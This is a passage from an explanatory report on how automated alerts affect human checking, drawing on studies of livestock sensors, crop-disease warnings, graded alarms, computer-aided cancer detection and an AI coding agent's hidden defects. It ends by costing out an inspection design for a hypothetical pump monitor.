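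Human scorers are also imperfect. *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection* reports that the CattleEye camera system was about as good as two experienced human scorers at rating how cows walk, and better than a human scorer at identifying cows with foot lesions. It can also score every cow several times a week.

An experiment with 60 grazing beef heifers had a much less favourable result. *Using precision tools to manage and evaluate the effects* examined the alerts from the animals' CowManager sensors afterwards and found 146 health alerts from 34 heifers. Only three of the 34 needed treatment, all for foot rot, a painful hoof infection. Staff found foot rot in nine other heifers, none of which had triggered an alert. Heifers without an alert were therefore more likely to need treatment (9 of 26) than those with one (3 of 34). The numbers are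 small, but a manager who inspected only the flagged animals would have missed three-quarters of the cases.

Alerts meant to predict disease have a similar weakness. In five British dairy herds, *Association between Prepartum Alerts Generated Using a Commercial Monitoring System and Health* found that cows with an alert before calving were more likely to need treatment afterwards. But the alerts missed too many of the cows that became ill, so farmers still had to monitor every cow to the same standard.

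### Sorting the list

Software that ranked animals by urgency would help farmers who can check only a few. Researchers have given such ranking little attention. *Prioritizing alarms from sensor-based detection models in livestock production* (Dominiak and Kristensen, 2017) reviewed 34 papers from two decades. Only three of them focused on reducing or prioritising alarms, according to *Spatial modeling of drinking patterns as a tool for reducing alarms* (Dominiak, 2017), a doctoral thesis that includes the review. None of the 34 described a model suitable for commercial herds, mainly because the models were not accurate enough.

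The review judged every model by the mastitis target of 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which Dominiak concedes may be too strict for other conditions. For example, a slightly lame cow that the system misses today will probably still be lame tomorrow, so the farmer gets another chance to find her.

The method that Dominiak considers the most promising of the three combines the robot's alert with other facts about the cow to estimate the chance that the alert is real. Steeneveld, van der Gaag and colleagues, who developed it, note that Dutch farmers said they already used such facts, or the details of the alert, to decide which cows to check. Hogeveen and colleagues are less hopeful, citing data in which a cow's history predicted her risk of mastitis but added little to what the sensors had already detected.

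On pig farms, an alert often concerns a group. Dominiak monitored how much pigs drank in several pens at once to detect diarrhoea and fouling, in which pigs start to lie where they should dung. The model performed best when it only had to predict which section of the building would have a problem within three days, but that is too vague to be much use to a farmer. It also gave too many false alarms. Microphones that detect coughing in a pig barn and cameras that track how a flock of chickens spreads across the floor also produce alerts about a group. The farmer can inspect the animals directly but first has to work out which ones are ill.

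### A blight warning for potatoes

Crop alerts often predict disease before anyone can see it. Potato growers in Britain use the Hutton Criteria, which warn of late blight when, on each of two consecutive days, the temperature stays at or above 10°C and relative humidity is at least 90% for six hours or more. The rule they replaced in 2017 required eleven such hours a day, so the new criteria give more warnings and should miss fewer outbreaks.

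A grower cannot check a blight warning by walking through the field, because newly infected leaves look healthy for several days and fungicide works best before infection. If the grower sprays and no blight appears, the grower cannot tell whether the spray worked or there was never any danger. Experience therefore teaches the grower much less about the warnings than it teaches a dairy farmer who checks an alert by examining the cow's milk.

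The warnings save money only if growers rely on the absence of a warning enough to skip a spray. Suppose a spray costs £30 a hectare and an outbreak it would have prevented costs £3,000. Skipping the spray is worthwhile only if the chance of such an outbreak is below 1%. A grower who isn't sure the system is that reliable has good reason to keep spraying, even if they believe most of its forecasts are right.

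### When the ventilation stops

A farmer who overlooks a mastitis alert can usually catch the problem at the next milking, but when a fan fails in a closed pig or poultry house, there may be only minutes to respond. For example, 30,000 chickens that each add 10 watts of heat to the air would produce 300 kilowatts. In a house that holds 8,000 cubic metres of air, this would raise the temperature by almost 2°C a minute at first. The rise slows as the walls and floor absorb heat, but on a hot day the house is already close to the highest temperature the birds can tolerate.

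EU Directive 98/58/EC, which sets minimum standards for farm animals, requires someone to inspect automatic or mechanical equipment at least once a day if the animals' health and well-being depend on it. Farmers must repair defects immediately or, if they can't, protect the animals in some other way. If the animals depend on artificial ventilation, the farm must also have a backup system that supplies enough fresh air and a regularly tested alarm that warns of a breakdown.

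These duties cover different failures. A daily inspection can find a worn belt or a flat battery but is too infrequent to catch a fan that stops at midnight. The alarm covers the hours between inspections, if it works when the power is off and the farmer hears the phone. The backup protects the animals if nobody responds. The alarm needs testing because a broken one is silent, just as a working one is when nothing is wrong. If an alarm breaks at a random moment, the fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average with monthly tests, and for three or four days with weekly tests.

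The directive also requires daily inspection of animals whose welfare depends on frequent human attention. This duty applies even when an app reports no problems. However, a quick walk through the barn can meet the requirement without revealing a mild udder infection, so the rule protects cows better from general neglect than from a missed mastitis alert.

### Do sensors weaken stockmanship?

Stockmanship is the skill of noticing from an animal's posture, appetite or behaviour that something is wrong. Farmers are among those who fear that sensors will erode this skill, a worry that Lee, Tedeschi and Seo (2026) mention in *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production*. The fear is plausible, because a farmer who no longer sees every udder twice a day gets less practice.

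The usual defence of sensors is that they let farmers spend their time on the animals that need it, which Hogeveen and colleagues call management by exception. Dominiak adds that farms have grown so large that staff already have less time for each pig during the daily check. On such farms, sensors may be replacing attention that the animals were no longer getting. But farmers might reasonably use the time they save to sleep or to keep more cows, rather than to spend longer with their animals. Bausewein and colleagues note that farmers buy milking robots for a lighter workload and more flexible hours.

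None of these studies measured either effect. *Precision Livestock Farming*, a review of the technology, found few studies showing any measurable benefit to animal health or productivity, partly because an alert can help an animal only by changing what the farmer does. The heifer experiment comes closest to testing stockmanship, since staff found nine lame animals that the sensors had missed. Human observation was still valuable on that farm, but the experiment cannot show whether the staff would have been as observant after five years of relying on alerts.

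Testing directly whether farmers lose skill at spotting illness would not be difficult. Before a farm installs sensors, the farmer could walk through the herd and name the cows that seem ill, and a vet could then examine every animal. Repeating this a year or two later, with the alert list hidden, would show how much the farmer's accuracy had fallen. A diary of working hours over the same period would show how much of the saved time the farmer spent on the cows.

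## Measures that keep operators checking, and how well they work

The farmers in Kentucky believed more than half of their alerts but went to look at only about a fifth of the cows, so convincing people that a system is accurate does not by itself make them check. Designers can change the alert, managers can change the job, and either can change whether the operator or the system judges first. Most experiments on these measures cover what people do after an alert. A measure that works then may not help when the system gives no alert, which is when it is hardest to notice that an operator has stopped checking.

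### Graded alerts

A yes-or-no alarm shows the technician the same red light whether a bearing has a 95% or a 5% chance of being cracked. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as red for "probable" and yellow for "possible". In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested one on people who were tracking a target while watching a display of four numbers. They concluded that such alarms can improve how people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load.

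*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared three alarm systems in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students placed orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information. Every system flagged 68 of 100 containers, and about 29 of those alerts were real.

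| Alarm colours | Share of alerts that were real | Alerts acted on | Real faults repaired (estimate) | Needless repairs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 43% | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Red, yellow | 88%, 29% | 16 of 16, 12 of 52 | 18 | 10 |
| Red, amber, yellow | 88%, 50%, 18% | 16 of 16, 12 of 18, 1 of 34 | 20 | 9 |

The estimates multiply the alerts acted on by the share that were real, which is reasonable because students could not tell real alerts from false ones of the same colour. The measured results agree with the estimates on needless repairs, which fell significantly with both graded systems, but missed faults did not fall significantly. The researchers suspect that students with three colours treated yellow as green. If so, a yes-or-no alarm with a higher threshold would have worked just as well.

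Treating yellow as green was sensible in the experiment, where a missed fault and a needless repair lost the same number of points. It would be expensive in a plant where a missed fault costs €5,000 and a wasted check €50. Suppose the hypothetical pump monitor marks an alert red if it meets the threshold that detects 70% of faults, and yellow otherwise. Of its 244 alerts, 60 would be red, 35 of them real, and 184 would be yellow, 10 of them real. Missed faults and wasted checks would cost about €35,000 if technicians checked both colours and about €76,000 if they checked only the red alerts. Technicians should therefore check every alert and use the colour to decide how soon.

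*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, by Wiczorek and Manzey, reported more favourable results from an earlier experiment in the same simulation. Graded alarms raised trust and improved performance on both tasks. People responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings, compared with about 70% of the yes-or-no alarms. They did best when they could also check the raw data. But in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, graded alarms had no benefit over yes-or-no alarms when checking the data took more effort, as it does for a technician who needs 20 to 30 minutes for a check.

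Grading also does not help operators catch a fault that the monitor misses. It could even make them more reassured when there is no alert, because the bearing has not even reached yellow.

### Confidence, explanations and quieter alarms

A confidence display shows how confident an aid is in each diagnosis, which can help operators decide which ones to doubt. Knowing only that the aid is right 90% of the time does not help them do this. In a flight-simulator experiment, pilots used a neural-network aid to detect and handle icing. Those who could see its confidence change from moment to moment had fewer stalls and abandoned unsuccessful responses sooner.

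The confidence figure has to be accurate, though, and a model that has drifted can assign high confidence to a wrong output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that uncertainty is harder to compute reliably for language models than for earlier predictive models.

The best factory result for explanations is still the heat-map experiment, in which inspectors' balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a refinement in which the system explains only its first choice when its confidence is high, and explains the alternatives too when its confidence is low. If the message about the pump gave a cracked outer ring a 55% chance and a loose coupling 35%, the technician would know which two faults to compare. This could make a wrong diagnosis easier to catch, if the technician has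 time to compare them.

Explanations normally come with alerts, but a designer could also provide them when there is no alert. The screen might show when the last good reading arrived, whether the sensor signal still has its normal background noise, and which faults the monitor cannot detect, such as a leaking seal. This would be inexpensive and would reveal a dead sensor or a broken data link, but not a cracked bearing that the model had scored as healthy.

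Another way to save attention is to quieten alarms that the operator already expects. Herdt and colleagues tested this with an eye tracker and a simulated water tank. An alarm appeared as a silent yellow outline, instead of a highlighted box with a chime, if the participant had looked at the reading at least twice in the few seconds before it reached its limit and the reading's behaviour made an alarm likely. The 24 engineering students preferred this to ordinary alarms, but it did not significantly improve their control of the tank.

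The method is risky because it treats looking at a reading as noticing what it shows. In the life-support experiments, some students opened every reading they needed but did not take in what the readings showed. Muting is safest for alarms that the operator has explicitly acknowledged. It can help a control room stay within the alarm-rate standards, but it has little benefit for a technician who works from a list and hears no chime.

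### Judging before seeing the system's mark

If an aid's answer influences how people read the evidence, an obvious remedy is to let them read the evidence first. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested this in two experiments, each with 20 participants who had no training in mammography. After some instruction, each participant searched 1,000 images per condition, including 100 that contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20, and left 20 unmarked.

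| Presentation | What the participant did | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mark from the start | Saw the image with any mark already on it and answered once | 26% in the first experiment, 29% in the second |
| Own answer first, mark optional | Answered without the mark, then chose whether to see it and answer again | 32% |
| Own answer first, mark always shown | Answered without the mark, then always saw the image again with any mark and confirmed or changed the answer | 21% |

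In the second experiment, which tested judging first directly, the same people missed 21% of cancers when they judged first and 29% when the mark was there from the start. False alarms did not increase significantly. The fall from 32% to 21% does not measure the benefit of judging first, because participants judged first in both of those conditions. In one, they could decline to see the mark, and they asked for it on only 34% of trials. The two figures also come from separate experiments.

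The improvement came from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was correct, judging first raised the share of cancers people missed from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that people became attached to their first answer. When there was no mark, the order made no significant difference, so the experiment gives no good evidence that judging first helps people catch problems the AI doesn't flag.

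One possible reason is that people search less carefully when they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched less of an image before the marks appeared than when they expected no marks. In Kunar's own experiment, people also hurried the second look, which took about half a second on average, compared with one and a quarter seconds for the first.

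For the pump, judging first suits diagnoses best. After an alert, the technician would look at the vibration trend and write down a suspected cause before the software showed its own. The software should then always show its diagnosis, since people may not ask for it. This adds a few minutes to a check if the technician opens the trend anyway. A plant whose monitor detects 90% of faults also has to watch for the drawback found with correct marks, because a technician who has just written "nothing wrong" may be reluctant to change it.

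### Handing the task back for a while

Automation can also return the whole task to the operator for a short time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation much like the 1993 one, where participants supervised an automated engine monitor. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at noticing the monitor's failures. One group then monitored the engine gauges without the automation for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. After the automation came back, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than before.

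This is encouraging because the failures were misses, which many other measures do not address. However, the abstract gives no detection rates, and the three half-hour sessions left only about 40 minutes to observe the benefit, which might be gone by the next shift.

A plant can give the job of assessing equipment back to its technicians without turning the monitor off. For example, the technicians could spend one week assessing 20 pumps from raw readings while the alerts for those pumps went to an engineer, who would pass on anything urgent. The technicians would practise a skill they may be losing, and the engineer could compare their findings with the monitor's. This takes extra labour, and the plant needs someone free to receive the alerts.

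### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Seeing a system fail can make people check more, much as training with failures does. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how long this lasts. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect that failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden defect that passed the checks.

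People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single correct task may have been enough to make them relax.

The second figure comes from only six people. Even if the 11 tasks were independent, the true rate could still be about 40%. Overall, people caught about 39% of hidden defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues allow for this in one analysis and still find the difference, but they call the result suggestive.

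In the life-support experiments, by contrast, one wrong diagnosis made students check more thoroughly through the next 20 correct ones. The type of failure may explain the difference. The wrong diagnosis taught students that the aid could mislead them without warning. The coding agent's visible failure came with a failed check and a comment, which may have taught people that the checks would catch any mistake. An alert-only system that reports its own sensor faults could give operators the same false confidence.

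The study is more informative about why checking fails. Of 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects, 65 included some checking beyond the compulsory test.

| Stage reached | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
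| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. Most of the losses came from checks that were too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 79% of the attempts in which people missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

An instruction to "verify the alert" is therefore too vague. A plant would do better to name the checks, such as comparing the vibration at the ball-pass frequency with last month's reading, and the portable meter's reading with the fixed sensor's. Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often but recognised more of the defects. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since the study had no comparison group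 without feedback.

### Accountability for results

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated flight followed most of an aid's wrong instructions. They later used the same kind of simulation to test the effect of accountability. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than other students. The effect therefore seems to depend on what people are accountable for. A plant that judges technicians by how quickly they close alerts makes them accountable for speed, and may get more careless closures.

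Better targets for the pumps would be faults found in time and sound bearings left alone. Managers would have to judge these over months and across the whole team, because one technician may see only a few real faults in a year. They would also need some count of missed faults, because otherwise a team that found no faults could look successful.

This measure costs little in equipment but is easy to misuse. It could turn into the kind of blame that Elish describes, and anxious technicians may replace sound parts to protect themselves. The students also faced questions about only a short simulation, which is quite different from months of routine work under the same manager.

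### Planted cases

Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and notify the screener afterwards that it was a test. Planted cases like this may help by measuring how often people miss things and by making targets less rare.

People miss more targets in visual search when targets are rare. Kunar cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did. When people expect to find nothing, they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Planting cases should make them search longer and accept weaker evidence, though accepting weaker evidence will also lead to more false alarms.

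A site could not plant enough faults to get the full benefit. If 1 pump in 200 has a real fault, planting one more in a round of 200 pumps raises the share of faulty pumps to 1%, the level at which Wolfe's participants still missed 30%. Raising it to 10% would take about 19 planted faults on every round, and technicians would soon spend most of their effort on tests.

The case for planting faults is stronger when the aim is to measure how often people miss them. Evans and colleagues, also cited by Kunar, slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into ordinary clinical reading and found that trained readers missed it 30% of the time. An engineer could similarly copy a recorded bearing fault into a healthy pump's vibration trend after the monitor has analysed the data. The status would stay normal, so only someone who looked at the trend would notice the fault.

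An engineer who plants a fake fault to test technicians must reveal it before anyone stops a pump, and must keep the real readings available throughout. Staff should know that tests happen and that a missed one will not count against them, or they may spend their time guessing which faults are fake. Estimating the miss rate precisely takes many tests. If technicians miss 6 of 20 planted faults, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%.

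### Auditing silence

A planted fault tests the person. To find out what the monitor misses, someone has to inspect pumps that it has not flagged. Suppose a share *p* of silences hide a fault. The chance that *n* randomly chosen silences are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still gives this result a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound, and for large *n*

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

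| Random checks, all clean | Upper bound on hidden faults | Time at 20 to 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 20–30 hours |
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 200–300 hours |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000–3,000 hours |

A plant needs about 6,000 clean checks (ones that find no fault) to rule out a hidden-fault rate above 1 in 2,000, which is more than a year's work for one person. A small audit may prove almost nothing, because even an unplugged monitor's silence is wrong only 1 time in 200. At that rate, 600 clean checks barely begin to show that a working monitor is better.

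Checks on even a good monitor would probably find some missed faults. The hypothetical monitor misses a fault in 1 of every 1,950 silences, so 6,000 checks would find about three. The upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n* after one fault, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three. Three faults in 6,000 checks would therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 770.

Detecting a serious decline takes fewer checks. If the monitor drifted until it caught only 30% of faults, there would be an undetected fault in about 1 of every 280 cases where it stayed silent, and 840 random checks of those cases would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the same number of checks would have a 35% chance of finding at least one even if the monitor had not drifted. Finding one missed fault is therefore a reason to check more pumps, but it doesn't prove that the monitor has failed.

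These figures assume the inspector recognises every fault. If the inspector catches only 80% of them, the number of checks needed rises from 6,000 to 7,500. Visiting one pump five times in a morning also does not count as five independent checks.

Targeted sampling finds hidden faults faster than random sampling. Under the bell curves assumed for the hypothetical monitor, about nine-tenths of missed faults score just below the alert threshold, in a band that contains only about 14% of the cases where the monitor raises no alert. A technician would find one fault per 300 checks in this band, compared with one per 1,950 at random. Other good candidates for checks are pumps whose readings have become unusually flat, newly repaired pumps and pump models that were missing from the training data.

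A targeted sample can't give an overall rate by itself, because faults that the sensor does not register at all can have ordinary scores and so be left out. The plant can combine the two kinds of sampling by weighting the results. If it checks one in ten of the cases without an alert that scored near the threshold, and one in a hundred of the rest, each fault found in the first group stands for about ten and each in the second for about a hundred.

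An audit also needs a record of what the system did not show. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose software for submarine crews that hides low-value cyber-security alerts when the crew is busy. It would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly force a person to review a sample. They consider both features necessary because operators could learn to approve whatever the software does as it hides more alerts. The proposal is untested, but a plant could easily apply the same two requirements to software that groups or ranks alarms.

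### Routine rounds

Inspection rounds have an advantage over one-off audits because faults such as cracked bearings persist. A technician can still find a fault that the monitor missed three weeks earlier, so one visit to every pump checks for faults missed during weeks without an alert.

By the earlier cost formula, a monitor that misses five faults a year justifies a round about every 27 days. The plant will rarely know the exact number of misses, but an average estimate is enough because the cost of waiting rises linearly with that number. If one miss a year and ten a year seem equally likely, the average is 5.5 and the best interval is 26 days, compared with 60 days if the plant assumed one miss. A technician who is unsure which figure is right should therefore make rounds more than twice as often as one who is sure the monitor misses only one fault a year.

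Rounds also let the plant count the faults the monitor misses. If the monitor missed five a year, a technician would find a new unflagged fault on roughly one round in three. If its detection rate fell to 30%, as in the earlier example, it would miss about 35 a year, and a technician would find two or three on each round. The plant would probably notice the change within two months.

This depends on technicians actually inspecting the pumps during rounds. A technician who already knows that every pump is "green" may walk past them, so the round should require a portable-meter reading at each pump and a comparison with the previous reading. No experiment described here tested rounds directly. The case for them rests on this arithmetic and on accidents such as Buncefield, where a level gauge stuck unnoticed.

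### A combined design for the pumps

Suppose a plant has 200 pumps and the monitor assesses each one weekly, or about 10,000 assessments a year. On the usual figures there are 50 faults, assumed for simplicity to be separate. The monitor flags 45 of them, never flags the other five, and raises 199 false alarms.

The technicians check red alerts the same day and yellow ones within a week, and they write down a suspected cause before the software shows its diagnosis. Every 27 days someone visits all the pumps with a portable meter, which takes about ten hours. Each month the technicians also assess 20 pumps from raw data, without seeing the alerts or scores. Ten are chosen at random, and ten are the unflagged pumps closest to the alert threshold. An engineer plants one fault a month in the trend data. Every quarter the manager reviews the team's results, including faults found without an alert.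 If the monitor fails, the team can fall back on the rounds and the portable meter.

| Part of the design | Hours a year | Where the closest evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 244 graded alerts | 81–122 | Students in a simulated chemical plant |
| Writing down a cause first | About 12 | Untrained participants searching mammograms |
| Rounds every 27 days | About 135 | Arithmetic and accident reports |
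| Assessing 20 pumps a month by hand | 80–120 | A flight simulation |
| One planted fault a month | About 12 | Visual-search experiments and clinical readers |
| Quarterly review of results | A few | Students in simulated flights |

The total is roughly 320 to 400 hours, or about a fifth to a quarter of one technician's year. The rounds provide most of the direct benefit. Suppose an unnoticed fault costs €100 a day until the bearing fails, for a total of €5,000. If a round finds it after two weeks on average, the plant saves about €3,650 per fault, or €18,000 a year for the five missed faults. At €50 an hour, the rounds cost just under €7,000.

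The hand assessments and planted faults cost another €4,600 to €6,600. Checking the ten pumps nearest the threshold might reveal one or two of the five faults missed in a year, some of which the rounds would have found anyway. These two measures are worth paying for mainly if they keep the technicians skilled enough for the rounds to work, and the evidence for that comes from other trades. A plant with less time should keep the rounds and drop the hand assessments first.

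The parts could also interfere with one another. Technicians who find planted faults may dismiss a real one as a test, and those busy with yellow alerts may rush the round. A plant could try the design on half its pumps, but with only two or three missed faults a year in each half, it would wait many years to see a clear difference in how many real faults technicians catch. It would get an answer sooner by planting faults equally in both halves.
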